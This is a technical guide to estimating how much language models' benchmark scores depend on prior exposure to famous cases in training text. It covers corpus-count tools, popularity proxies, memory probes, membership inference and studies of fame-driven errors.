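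The saving makes searches slower and more limited. Counting a 20-character name is still fast, taking up to a second, but searching for documents that contain two separate names is impractical. The tester has to search for one distinctive phrase, download the matching documents and filter them locally. Retrieving 3,000 characters takes up to 4.5 seconds, so fetching 1,200 documents one after another could take an hour and a half. Searches are also exact and case-sensitive. A public interface is available, but according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* the developers can't guarantee that every request will succeed, so a program that uses it should retry failed requests.

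OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a name. It finds the longest word sequences in the answer that also occur verbatim in the model's training text, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The developers run it on machines with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of fast disk, but anyone can use it on the Allen Institute's website.

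OLMoTrace returns at most ten documents per sequence, so it can't supply a count, but it can help improve a query. A tester can ask an OLMo model about the Calder Point explosion and check the documents for names missing from the list. Not all the documents will be useful, since GPT-4o judged only 55% of the top five to be relevant. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also caution against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer.

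### Proxies for closed models

Testers can't check a proxy against a closed model's training text. The closest substitute is to check it on an open model, as *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* does for OLMo. The researchers sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organizations, artworks and products) and counted how often each one's names occurred in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. From each type they kept the 200 entities with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest, 2,000 in all.

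They compared these counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015, when the statistics begin, to December 2024, the cutoff of the training text. They also asked two OLMo models how popular the entities were, first as a rating from 0 to 1,000 and then by choosing the more popular of two entities. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to compute scores from pairwise contests. The rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types, were:

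| Proxy | All entities | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Ratings by the larger model | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Pairwise judgments by the smaller model | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Pairwise judgments by the larger model | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The overall figure of 0.76 for page views is less impressive than it looks, because the sample leaves out everything between the two extremes. Suppose a proxy placed every highly exposed entity above every little-exposed one. With two groups of equal size, its overall rank correlation would be

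$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25 \times \frac{\rho_{\text{high}} + \rho_{\text{low}}}{2}$$

where $\rho_{\text{high}}$ and $\rho_{\text{low}}$ are the correlations within the groups. Even if it ordered the entities within each group at random, it would score 0.75. So page views could reach 0.76 almost entirely by telling the two groups apart.

Among the least exposed entities, page views were close to useless for estimating exposure, with correlations of 0.00 for people, −0.02 for places and 0.27 for products. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.10 means that page views put two random obscure entities in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The larger model's pairwise judgments, with a correlation of 0.31, would do so about 60% of the time.

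Counts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, were also a poor guide. He and colleagues compared how often entities appeared in Wikidata facts with how often their names appeared in Dolma. The correlation between the logarithms of the two counts was only 0.29. That isn't directly comparable with 0.76, because they included entities at every level of exposure. They also added up the counts for all of an entity's names without removing ambiguous ones, so part of the mismatch may come from errors in the Dolma counts.

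Combining several proxies has not solved the problem either. For *KGHaluBench*, a test of factual knowledge, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined seven statistics about each entity, including page views, the length of its Wikipedia article and its number of identifiers in other databases. They put the statistics on a logarithmic scale and learned the weights from 34 models' answers. Together with an estimate of how hard the requested details were, this predicted the difficulty of each question. On questions they had set aside, the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and the models' scores was −0.40. The sign is right, but most of the variation remained unexplained. (This measures how well the statistics predict scores, which also depend on much besides exposure.)

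An open corpus can serve as a proxy for a closed one, since developers collect much of their text from the same web. He and colleagues found some evidence for this using married couples in which one partner's names occurred at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's at most 1,000 times. They asked models to confirm each marriage. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text Meta has not published, did so for 74% of couples when the question began with the famous partner and 55% when it began with the obscure one. The OLMo models also confirmed more marriages when the famous partner came first. People who were famous or obscure in Dolma were apparently also famous or obscure in Llama's training text, though the test compared only partners whose Dolma counts differed by a factor of at least 100.

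These results support using proxies to separate famous cases from obscure ones, but not to rank the obscure ones. A tester should therefore use a few broad groups and put all the obscure cases in one. If a tester instead split 100 obscure accidents into halves by page views and compared the model's accuracy on each, both halves would probably appear about equally often in the training text. The scores might then not differ even if exposure strongly affects accuracy.

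All of this evidence concerns entities, and events pose extra problems. Many obscure accidents have no Wikipedia article, and page views for the company or town involved mostly measure interest in other things. For an accident from 2005, page-view statistics miss the first ten years. The tester should stop counting at the model's training cutoff, as the OLMo researchers did, because a later anniversary or film can make an old case popular again. It also helps to record the highest daily count along with the total, since peak attention can help predict whether a model recognizes a case.

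Infini-News' *API v2* documents a University of Graz service that counts how often a phrase appears in a collection of crawled news articles, optionally restricted by year. It counts every occurrence, so the total can exceed the number of articles that contain the phrase.

### What suits which budget

| Resources | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| An afternoon | Counts from infini-gram's public service | Wikipedia page views |
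| A week or two of reading | The full procedure, with a sample of documents for each case | Page views, checked against corrected counts from Common Crawl |
| A few thousand model queries | Not needed | Pairwise judgments by the model |
| One large server for days or weeks | An index of a corpus that no public service covers | An index of specialist text, such as court decisions |
| A computing cluster | An index of the model's complete training text | Rarely worthwhile |

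For most tests of a closed model, page views and one corpus count are enough to sort cases into three or four strata. If the two measures disagree about a case, the tester can read some of the matching documents to find out why, or exclude the case from comparisons between strata.

Pairwise judgments are practical for a small test. Comparing each of 200 cases with every other takes 19,900 pairs, or 59,700 queries if the tester asks about each pair three times, as the OLMo researchers did. But the tester can fit the Bradley–Terry model without comparing every pair. Comparing each case with 20 others takes 2,000 pairs, or 6,000 queries. The resulting ranking improves on page views most among obscure cases, but even there it will contain many mistakes.

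Indexing a complete modern corpus takes substantial computing power and storage. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* used 16 machines, each with 380 processor cores, for seven days, and about 100 terabytes of storage. Building such an index makes sense for a group that plans to run many tests on the same open models. Someone with a single test should first check whether a public index already covers the model's training text.

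### Signs of a wrong count

If an event shares its name with something else, the count is usually far too high. The quickest check is to look for documents from before the event. If Infini-News finds "Calder Point disaster" in articles from 2012 and the explosion happened in 2014, the phrase must also refer to something else. A low share of relevant documents in the sample also suggests a shared name.

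Searching only in English can undercount a case covered mostly in another language. A train crash in Serbia may have thousands of articles in Serbian and a handful in English, so a search for its English name will make it look obscure. One sign is a Serbian Wikipedia article with far more page views than the English one. The tester should then add the local names, in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and search for spellings with and without accents, because an exact search treats "Modrić" and "Modric" as different words.

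Documents that describe a case without naming it are the hardest to find. A news story may refer only to "last week's refinery blast", and a textbook may retell an accident without saying where it happened. If the query misses many of the documents the tester collected by hand, the lack of a name in them is a likely reason. Another sign of such documents is that an OLMo model can describe a case in detail even though the search found almost nothing about it.

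Software can find some of these indirect references. Gottesman and colleagues used one program to link names to their subjects and another to work out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In their tests, at least 97% of the passages found this way were about the right subject. But processing 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the OLMo corpus is about 2,000 times as large. A tester could realistically run such programs only on a small part of it, such as documents that mention the town and the year.

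With a few hundred cases, it helps to plot each case's corpus count against its page views, both on a logarithmic scale, and check the 20 cases farthest from the trend. A case with many documents but few page views often shares its name with something else. If a case has many page views but few documents, the tester may have forgotten another name for it.

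## Test what the model already knows about a case

Two models trained on the same articles about an accident can retain different amounts, so counting the articles doesn't show what a particular model retained. A model can also lose what it has learned. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted documents into the last stage of a small OLMo model's pretraining and measured how much this raised the probability the model assigned to their text. For documents inserted early in that stage, at least 79% of the increase had disappeared by the end of the stage.

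Asking a model whether it knows a case doesn't show what it knows about it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked models which of two names they recognized better. Each model's ranking followed how widely known the names were among 36 models (a correlation of about 0.6) but had almost no relation to what that model itself could say about them. Pairwise judgments can therefore help estimate exposure, but they can't replace testing the model's memory.

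The tester instead has to ask for something that a model could hardly supply without remembering the case. There are four such probes, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Probe | The prompt contains | The model must supply | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The test's description of the case | The case's name or place | Match with a list of accepted names |
| Masked name | A short passage with one name removed | The missing name | Exact match |
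| Outcome | The case's name or date | The cause, verdict or result | Match with the official record |
| Details | The case's name and a little context | Facts that the prompt leaves out | A judge compares the answer with a reference text |

For all of the probes, the tester should turn off web search, start a new conversation for each question and ask the question several times. If the model will reason step by step in the real test, it should also do so in the probes.

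### Controls for guessing

A model can pass a probe by guessing, so every probe needs controls. Cases from after the model's training cutoff show how often it guesses right, because it can't have memorized the answers. Invented cases, which have no correct answer, show how often the model makes up an answer and how often the scoring accepts it.

The date in a prompt can make a post-cutoff control unreliable. A model may answer "unknown" simply because the year is later than any it learned about, yet guess freely about earlier years. Some of the invented cases should therefore be dated well before the cutoff.

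The controls should also resemble the real cases in type and level of detail, and there should be enough of them to estimate how often the model passes by luck. If the model passes none of 30 controls, that true rate could still be about 10%.

### Name the case from its description

For this probe, the tester copies the description from the test item and adds an instruction such as "Which real accident does this describe? Give the place and year, or answer 'unknown'." The correct place should count as a pass, but the correct year alone should not, because the description may narrow down the year.

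*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, screened its stories with a similar probe. It showed each model the first 300 words of a story and asked it to identify the work. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, tested whether models could identify a company from three excerpts of its financial filings, with the names replaced but the figures unchanged. A Qwen model named the right company in 65.6% of the tests and a DeepSeek model in 79.2%.

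Famous cases are also the most likely guesses. A model might answer "Texas City", the site of a notorious explosion in 2005, when asked about almost any American refinery accident. It would then get the Texas City case right without having recognized anything in the description. To check for this, the tester can count how often the model gives the same answer for other refinery accidents. If it answers "Texas City" for 90% of descriptions of the Texas City explosion and 40% of descriptions of other accidents, the 90% greatly overstates how often it recognized the case.

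### Fill in a masked name

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced the name-cloze test to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, and replaced that name with a blank. They told the model that it had seen the passage in training and must guess the name "even if you are uncertain". A book's score was the share of 100 passages for which the model gave exactly the right name.

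The passages gave almost no clue to the missing names. One of the researchers tried to fill them in without looking anything up and got none right, and always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. For a group of English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain, the average was 2%.

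When the models were wrong, they were about four times as likely to give a name associated with books they had memorized as one associated with books they had not. A wrong answer can therefore come from memory of a different book.

To adapt the method to an accident, the tester can take about ten passages from different articles, since few accidents have enough coverage for 100 suitable ones, then mask the town or the operator and remove all other names. News stories also give more clues than novels. A reader who learns that a refinery stood on the Texas coast has only a few towns to choose from. In *ANIMASK*, some masked names were so easy to guess that models filled them in without knowing the story. *ANIMASK* reviewed by hand every apparent sign that a model remembered a story, found that none was real, and replaced one story whose names any model could guess.

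Later results for name cloze have been poor. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues tried it and several other tests on six models from 2023 and 2024 in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026). None of the tests reliably distinguished text that the models had probably trained on from text published later. More capable models filled in more names in both kinds of text, which suggests that they inferred some names from context.

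This result matters less for historical cases than it may seem. In the Wikipedia half of the experiment, Janicki and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2025 versions of the same articles, so a model that knew the subject could fill in the name in either version. That would be a problem for someone trying to establish which version was in the training text, but not for a tester who only wants to know whether the model knows the case.

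### State the outcome from a name or date

The tester names the case without describing it and asks, for example, "What caused the 2014 explosion at the Norvane plant in Calder Point? If you do not remember, answer 'unknown'." For a court decision, the tester asks who won. The answer counts as correct if it matches the official record.

Some outcomes are easy to guess. Suppose a model gives the right winner for a share $h$ of the old decisions and a share $g$ of comparable post-cutoff decisions. If it guesses equally well in both groups, the share of old outcomes it actually remembers is

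$$k = \frac{h - g}{1 - g}$$

The model got 84% of old decisions right and 60% of new ones, so it has memorized about 60% of the old outcomes. This estimate is quite sensitive to the guessing rate, which comes from only 50 new decisions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, which would put the memorized share anywhere from 70% down to 39%.

Numerical answers need a margin of error. Ye asked two models for companies' annual revenue in years after the historical date of a simulated forecast, and accepted answers within 5%. Qwen was right in 49% of its attempts and DeepSeek in 84%. A model could sometimes get this close by projecting steady growth from the previous year's figure, so revenue from after the training cutoff would be a useful control.

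*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answer. The prompt gives a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it produces a word, it assigns a probability to each, and the lookahead propensity is the total for the two answers that commit to a direction:

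$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

Kodak's shares rose as much as 318% on July 29, 2020, after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

Across 91,357 company-date pairs from 2012 to 2023, the average lookahead propensity was 0.41. In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, it was 0.000007. For a less publicized fact, whether a company's capital spending rose or fell in a given quarter, the average was 0.03 even before the cutoff. A tester should therefore probe for the same kind of fact that the test covers.

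A high value shows only that the model commits to an answer. To check whether the answers contained real information, the researchers compared them with the actual returns. Where the lookahead propensity was above the median, returns were about 0.6 percentage points higher on days when the model was certain of "up" than on days when it was certain of "down". Below the median, they found no relationship. The gap would probably have been several times as large if all the confident answers had been right, so many of them must have been wrong. When the outcome is known, counting correct answers is better than counting confident ones.

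The researchers then tested whether memory affected the model's forecasts. They showed it a news headline and had it predict whether the news was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. With $F$ for this forecast and $r$ for the next day's return in percent, they estimated

$$r = \varphi F + \eta\,\text{LAP} + \delta\,(F \times \text{LAP}) + \text{company and date effects} + \text{error}$$

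If the model's forecasts are more accurate where it remembers the outcome, $\delta$ should be positive. The estimates were 0.141 for $\varphi$ and 0.162 for $\delta$. A forecast one step more favorable was associated with a return 0.14 points higher when the lookahead propensity was zero, and 0.30 points higher when it was one. The estimate of $\delta$ was 3.6 times its standard error before the cutoff but only 1.1 times afterwards.

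The drop after the cutoff is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lookahead propensity hardly varied in 2024, so the regression had little chance of detecting an interaction. The earlier result could also have arisen without the model using its memory to forecast. Models probably remember days with big price movements best, and on those days a correct forecast goes with a larger return even if the model made it from the headline alone.

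That second problem doesn't arise when answers are simply right or wrong. The tester can check whether the model does better on cases whose outcome it recalled than on equally difficult cases whose outcome it didn't, though equally difficult cases are hard to find.

### Supply details that the prompt leaves out

The most demanding probe is an open question. Li and Shi used "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]", with an option to answer "unknown". The context was just enough to identify the subject, such as a person's job and field. A second model judged the answer using a reference text. An answer passed if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that the tested model could not have guessed or taken from the prompt.

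A subject's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that passed. Li and Shi call this recognition, but it measures recall in the sense used here, because the prompt supplies the name.

The controls were invented people, products and papers. At most 2% of answers about invented people and products passed. The figure was 6% for invented papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the paper's contents. The rule against counting facts from the prompt was also necessary. An earlier scoring method gave credit for overlap with the reference text, so models appeared to know more about software creators when the prompt mentioned what those people had made. The models were repeating the prompt, and the improvement vanished under the stricter rule.

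Li and Shi applied the probe to 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and compared the results with page views of each event's English Wikipedia article during its first year. The prompts gave only the event's name, type, place, month and year. On average, 61% of models passed for the least-viewed tenth of events and 95% for the most-viewed tenth. Every event had a Wikipedia article with at least 1,000 views, so the results don't extend to accidents that hardly anyone wrote about.

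Li and Shi divided total attention into its peak, the highest number of views in a day, and its duration, the total divided by the peak. The peak alone explained 34% of the variation in recall, and duration explained only another 4.5 percentage points. A difference of one standard deviation in peak, on the logarithmic scale, went with a change of 12.7 points in the share of models that passed, compared with 4.3 points for duration. Li and Shi suggest that most documents about an event are written at the height of the coverage, though they did not count documents.

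Long-lasting attention probably also affects recall. Peak and duration together explained 38.7% of the variation, the same as total views alone, which suggests that doubling the duration raised recall about as much as doubling the peak. The peak explains more of the variation than the duration does, mainly because events differ much more in their peaks than in their durations. For sorting cases into strata, total views would work as well as the two figures together.

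A tester who uses this probe for accidents should score the cause separately from other facts. A model may recall that six people died at Calder Point but not why the plant exploded. Recalling the death toll shows that the model knows the case, but only recalling the cause would let it answer a diagnosis question from memory.

### Membership inference

Another approach, membership inference, looks for signs that a particular document was in the model's training text, regardless of what the model can say. The simplest version runs the document through the model and averages the log probabilities it assigned to each token. A high average means the model predicted the text well, perhaps because it had trained on it. Other versions average the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, or compare the result with that of a reference model, since some texts are predictable for any model.

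The method requires the probability of every token in the document, which many commercial services don't provide. It is also hard to evaluate. Researchers have often compared documents from before a model's cutoff with later ones, but Banaei and colleagues cite evidence that a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart by topic and style, without using the model.

Their own experiment avoided this problem. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the OLMo model's training text. They could then compare the model with an almost identical one that had not seen the inserted documents, a comparison that outsiders normally can't make.

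The results for 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, each inserted once, were weak. A standard measure is the chance that an inserted document scores higher than one left out, so guessing would give 50%. Methods without a reference model stayed within seven points of that. With the ideal reference model, the figure was 76.7%, but when the test could wrongly flag only 1% of the documents left out, it caught just 3.8% of those inserted. A better scoring method with a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share caught to 31.4%.

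Repetition makes detection easier. Research papers had to appear between four and eight times in the training data before the test caught most of them. Evidence also adds up across documents, and 13 matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection.

Related documents distort the test's results. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar ones. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. For a famous accident with thousands of overlapping articles, knowing whether one of them was in the training text is not very informative anyway. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a "blurred target" because an unseen text may largely repeat one in the training data,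 and a paraphrase may preserve information without matching the original.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, found two further problems when they applied membership inference to stock forecasts by seven models. The scores seemed to show which models had a given date in their training text, with success rates of up to 99%. But some models give higher scores than others to everything, and adjusting for this reduced the rates to between 49% and 54%. A combined score that included the time between each date and the model's cutoff separated "seen" from "unseen" dates perfectly, but only because the researchers had used the cutoff to define those labels. They withdrew the paper's earlier claim that filtering forecasts with these scores improved investment returns.

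Membership inference is rarely worth the effort for a test built from past cases. Even a perfect result would show only that a document was in the training text, but the tester needs to know whether the model can recall the answer.

### What a model can recall and what it uses

A strong probe can bring out memories that don't affect the model's ordinary answers. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured this for word-for-word memory in three open models. When given the first 50 tokens of a training document, a model reproduced 4 to 57 times as much training text as when given ordinary sentences. However, the models often reproduced just as much with no prompt, mostly software licences, code and templates.

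If a tester pastes in the opening of an official accident report and the model completes the report, the tester learns what the model can recall. The model may recall much less from a test item about the accident, because the item is more like an ordinary sentence than like the report's opening.

Ye's experiment suggests that a model may not use facts even when it can recall them easily. In 48 tasks, an AI agent had to predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth, using only filings from before a historical date. DeepSeek could state the later revenue in 84% of direct questions, but it was right in 29 tasks whether the company names were real or replaced. Qwen, which recalled less, was right in 36 tasks with real names and 31 with replaced names. The models could often work out the real names, which makes the comparison less reliable.

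Ye also expected both agents to look up more about the company whose future they remembered better. Neither did, and DeepSeek looked up less about it. When Ye put one company's future revenue in the prompt, the agents' choices shifted towards that company, but their searches did not clearly change. A tester who looks only at an agent's searches could therefore miss knowledge that affects its answer.

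If a model's answer includes true details that the prompt left out, such as the correct serial number of a failed valve, the model is drawing on its memory of the case. The absence of such details proves little, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

### What a failed probe shows

A model that fails to answer a probe question under one set of conditions may still have stored the information. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. They then asked four ordinary questions about the same fact, with different wordings and in both directions.

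Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not otherwise recall. The gap between popular and obscure facts was small for storage and much larger for recall. A failed probe is therefore especially weak evidence that a model doesn't know about an obscure case.

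A model may also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. It may correctly answer where Oasis played its first concert, yet fail to name the band that played its first concert at that club. Models may have the same trouble naming a case from its description, because articles usually give the name before the details. Calderon and colleagues found no such disadvantage when the models could choose from a list of answers. A tester can therefore repeat a failed naming probe as a multiple-choice question, with other cases of the same type as alternatives. Asking the same kind of question about the controls shows how often the model picks the right answer by guessing.

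Repeating the same question gives limited assurance, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% on that question. For the cases that matter most, the tester can use Calderon and colleagues' method of giving the model a published account that stops just before the cause. If the model still can't complete it, and does no better than on accidents that happened after its training cutoff, it is unlikely to state the cause from memory during the test. A vague association might still make the right answer seem more plausible to the model, particularly if the test lists possible causes.

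## How much prominence changes scores

A tester who knows which cases a model remembers still has to measure how much that memory adds to the score. Comparing scores on famous and obscure cases gives only a rough estimate, because they are also different kinds of cases. Experiments that change only one thing, such as the training text or a name in the prompt, give a better estimate. So far, the clearest gains from prominence are on factual questions.

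### Questions about facts

Kandpal and colleagues came closest to showing cause, because they changed the training text itself. Their correlation between accuracy and the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer also indicates the rough size of the effect. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly with about ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

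These counts include many documents that don't give the answer. The team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and 33% contained enough information to answer the question. A count of 10,000 therefore means roughly 3,300 documents that give the answer.

Documents that mention only the subject seem to help very little. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer correlated with accuracy. This is another reason to count the documents that state an accident's cause.

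In the retraining experiment, accuracy fell mainly on questions that had lost many documents, which supports a causal reading. However, deleting the documents removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. A weaker model would lose the most accuracy on questions the first model got right, which were the ones with many documents, so the shorter training may explain part of the drop. The experiment also removed every relevant document at once, so it shows what happens when a model has read nothing about a fact, but not how much a model gains from reading 1,000 documents instead of 100.

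Kandpal and colleagues also compared five training corpora. Document counts for the same questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 for every pair of corpora. This supports using an open corpus as a proxy for a closed one.

Dahl and colleagues drew their cases at random, which is rare in this field, though they could not change the training text. They took 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the US federal courts, across years and regions, and sent four 2023 models more than 800,000 queries. The questions ranged from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. On questions with a known answer, error rates ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

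The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Part of that difference comes from the questions, because the citation in the prompt reveals the level of the court. When a model is asked which court decided a case, there is one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

A comparison among Supreme Court cases alone avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked those cases by PageRank, which gives a case a high score if other high-scoring cases cite it. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and they fell sharply from about the 90th percentile for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but not for Llama 2. For tests like this one, the most prominent stratum should be narrow. If a tester split the cases in half, the upper half would contain four less prominent cases for every case in the top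 tenth, and averaging them together would hide most of the effect.

The models did best on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones, so a tester comparing famous and obscure decisions should match them by date. A court's influence among lawyers did not reliably predict the models' scores. Of all the federal appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

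No one appears to have repeated this study on current models. The nearest follow-up, *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), compares places instead of cases. It tested three models from late 2024 by asking them to summarize the relevant law for the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models made errors 45% of the time for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. For Sydney, they were wrong in 39% of their references to a national employment law and in all 32 references to a state tenancy law. The amount of text online about each law may explain these differences, but the paper did not test that.

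Two other studies measured how much models know about subjects at different levels of popularity. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has about 18,000 questions, divided equally among popular, middling and obscure subjects. Each group of subjects has a third of the total popularity, measured by views, votes or the number of recorded facts. The popular group is therefore tiny, and more than 99.9% of films, for example, count as obscure.

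Giordano and Razniewski grouped Wikipedia subjects by their number of entries in Wikidata. The top 5% formed the popular group, the next 33% the middling group and the remaining 62% the obscure group. They drew 200 subjects from each group.

The last column of the table applies the bias formula to these results, assuming that famous cases make up 60% of the items but only 1% of the population, as in the invented accident test.

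| Model | Measure | Popular | Middling | Obscure | Salience bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Questions answered correctly | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% | +15.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Documented facts produced | 38.7% | 28.5% | 24.2% | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Documented facts produced | 36.2% | 27.7% | 26.4% | +6.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Documented facts produced | 8.1% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 0.0 points |

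Even a badly skewed test of factual knowledge would thus overstate these models' scores by 0 to 16 points. The invented example had a bias of 27.8 points because it assumed a gap of 40 points between famous and obscure accidents, about twice the largest gap in the table. The two studies used different measures and groups, so GPT-4's larger bias does not mean that the problem has shrunk since 2023. The figures for the three newer models may also be too low. Wikidata counts are a poor guide to exposure, so each group probably mixes subjects that appeared often in the models' training data with others that rarely appeared.

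The gap also depends on how the tester scores a refusal to answer. Sun and colleagues told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. GPT-4 gave no answer to 36% of questions about popular subjects and 65% of those about obscure ones. As a result, it gave more wrong answers about popular subjects (23%) than about obscure ones (16%). Of the questions it answered, it got 63% right on popular subjects and 54% on obscure ones. The gap is 21 points if "unsure" counts as wrong and 9 points if the tester leaves those questions out.

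Giordano and Razniewski also compared how models answered about ten kinds of subject. GPT-5.4 produced 40% of the documented facts about events but only 14% of those about people, and it returned nothing for 32 of 100 people. They suspect that safety training made the model withhold information about people. All three models did best on events, so averages over all subjects may understate what a model can recall about an accident or a market crash. However, the groups were not matched for popularity.

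### When fame causes errors

A model can also get a famous case wrong because it is famous. For example, Barack Obama lived in Chicago, and the two names appear together in a lot of text, so a model asked where he was born may answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this kind of error happens.

They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements. To find out whether a wrong answer came from an association with the subject, they blocked the connections through which the model uses the subject's name when it produces an answer. If this changed the model's predicted probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as associated. They then divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views:

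| Answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, driven by association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong for other reasons | 94% | 34% |

Popularity made the model much more accurate overall, but it also raised the share of errors that came from association, from about 1% on the least-viewed subjects to 29% on the most-viewed. Errors from association are hard to catch automatically. Cheang and colleagues tried several methods that use a model's internal activity or confidence to separate wrong answers from right ones. Guessing would rank a wrong answer and a right one in the correct order 50% of the time. For Llama, the methods did so 86% to 93% of the time when the error had another cause, but only 48% to 69% of the time when it came from association.

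In a test about accidents, a model asked about a lesser-known fire at a company with one notorious disaster may give the cause of the disaster instead. Dahl and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models who wrote Supreme Court opinions. The models named a few justices far too often, with Llama 2 favouring Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favouring John McLean.

The most thorough evidence comes from satellite and aerial photographs. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, asked 27 models whether an image showed buildings damaged by a disaster. They used 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters, each with one image from before the disaster, when every building was intact, and one showing damage. They changed only a sentence naming a place, which came before the question. In their opening example, a model correctly reports no damage in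 an image of the port of Beirut from before the explosion of August 2020. When the prompt names the port, the model reports damage, although the prompt never mentions the explosion.

The control places in the table have had no well-known disaster. The last column is the accuracy these rates would give on a test with equal numbers of intact and damaged images.

| Sentence before the question | Intact images called damaged | Damaged images called damaged | Accuracy on a balanced test |
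|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% | 81% |
| Name of the place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% | 80% |
| Name of the place and date of the disaster | 21.6% | 77.3% | 78% |
| Name of a control place | 2.5% | 54.5% | 76% |

Naming the real place made the models more likely to report damage of any kind, but no better at telling damaged buildings from intact ones. The effect on a score depends on the images in the test. Giving the place and date would raise the score by about 9 points if every image showed damage, and lower it by 14 points if every image showed intact buildings. Tests built from past incidents consist mostly of things that went wrong, so a model biased toward reporting problems at famous sites will look more skilful than it is. Adding cases from the same sites on days when nothing went wrong would reveal this bias.

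The effect persisted in recent models, but its size varied widely. False alarms rose in 24 of the 27 models when the prompt named the place. They rose from 22% to 34% for GPT-6.1 Sol but stayed at about 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether memory of the disaster was responsible. They measured exposure with infini-gram, by counting several phrases specific to each disaster and taking the largest count. For recall, they combined three text-only measures:

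- how strongly a model preferred the right place to similar places after reading a description that left out the location
- how much more probable the model found the opening of the Wikipedia article than a copy with the wrong place and dates
- how many of five factual questions about the disaster it answered correctly

Disasters mentioned more often in the training text of two OLMo models had higher recall scores in those models (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.59). In ten open-weight (downloadable) models, recall predicted how much the place and date increased false alarms (correlation of 0.55). The number of mentions in a general web corpus was a weaker predictor (0.24), and with only 43 disasters, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. A tester who can run recall probes will therefore probably learn more from them than from counting mentions.

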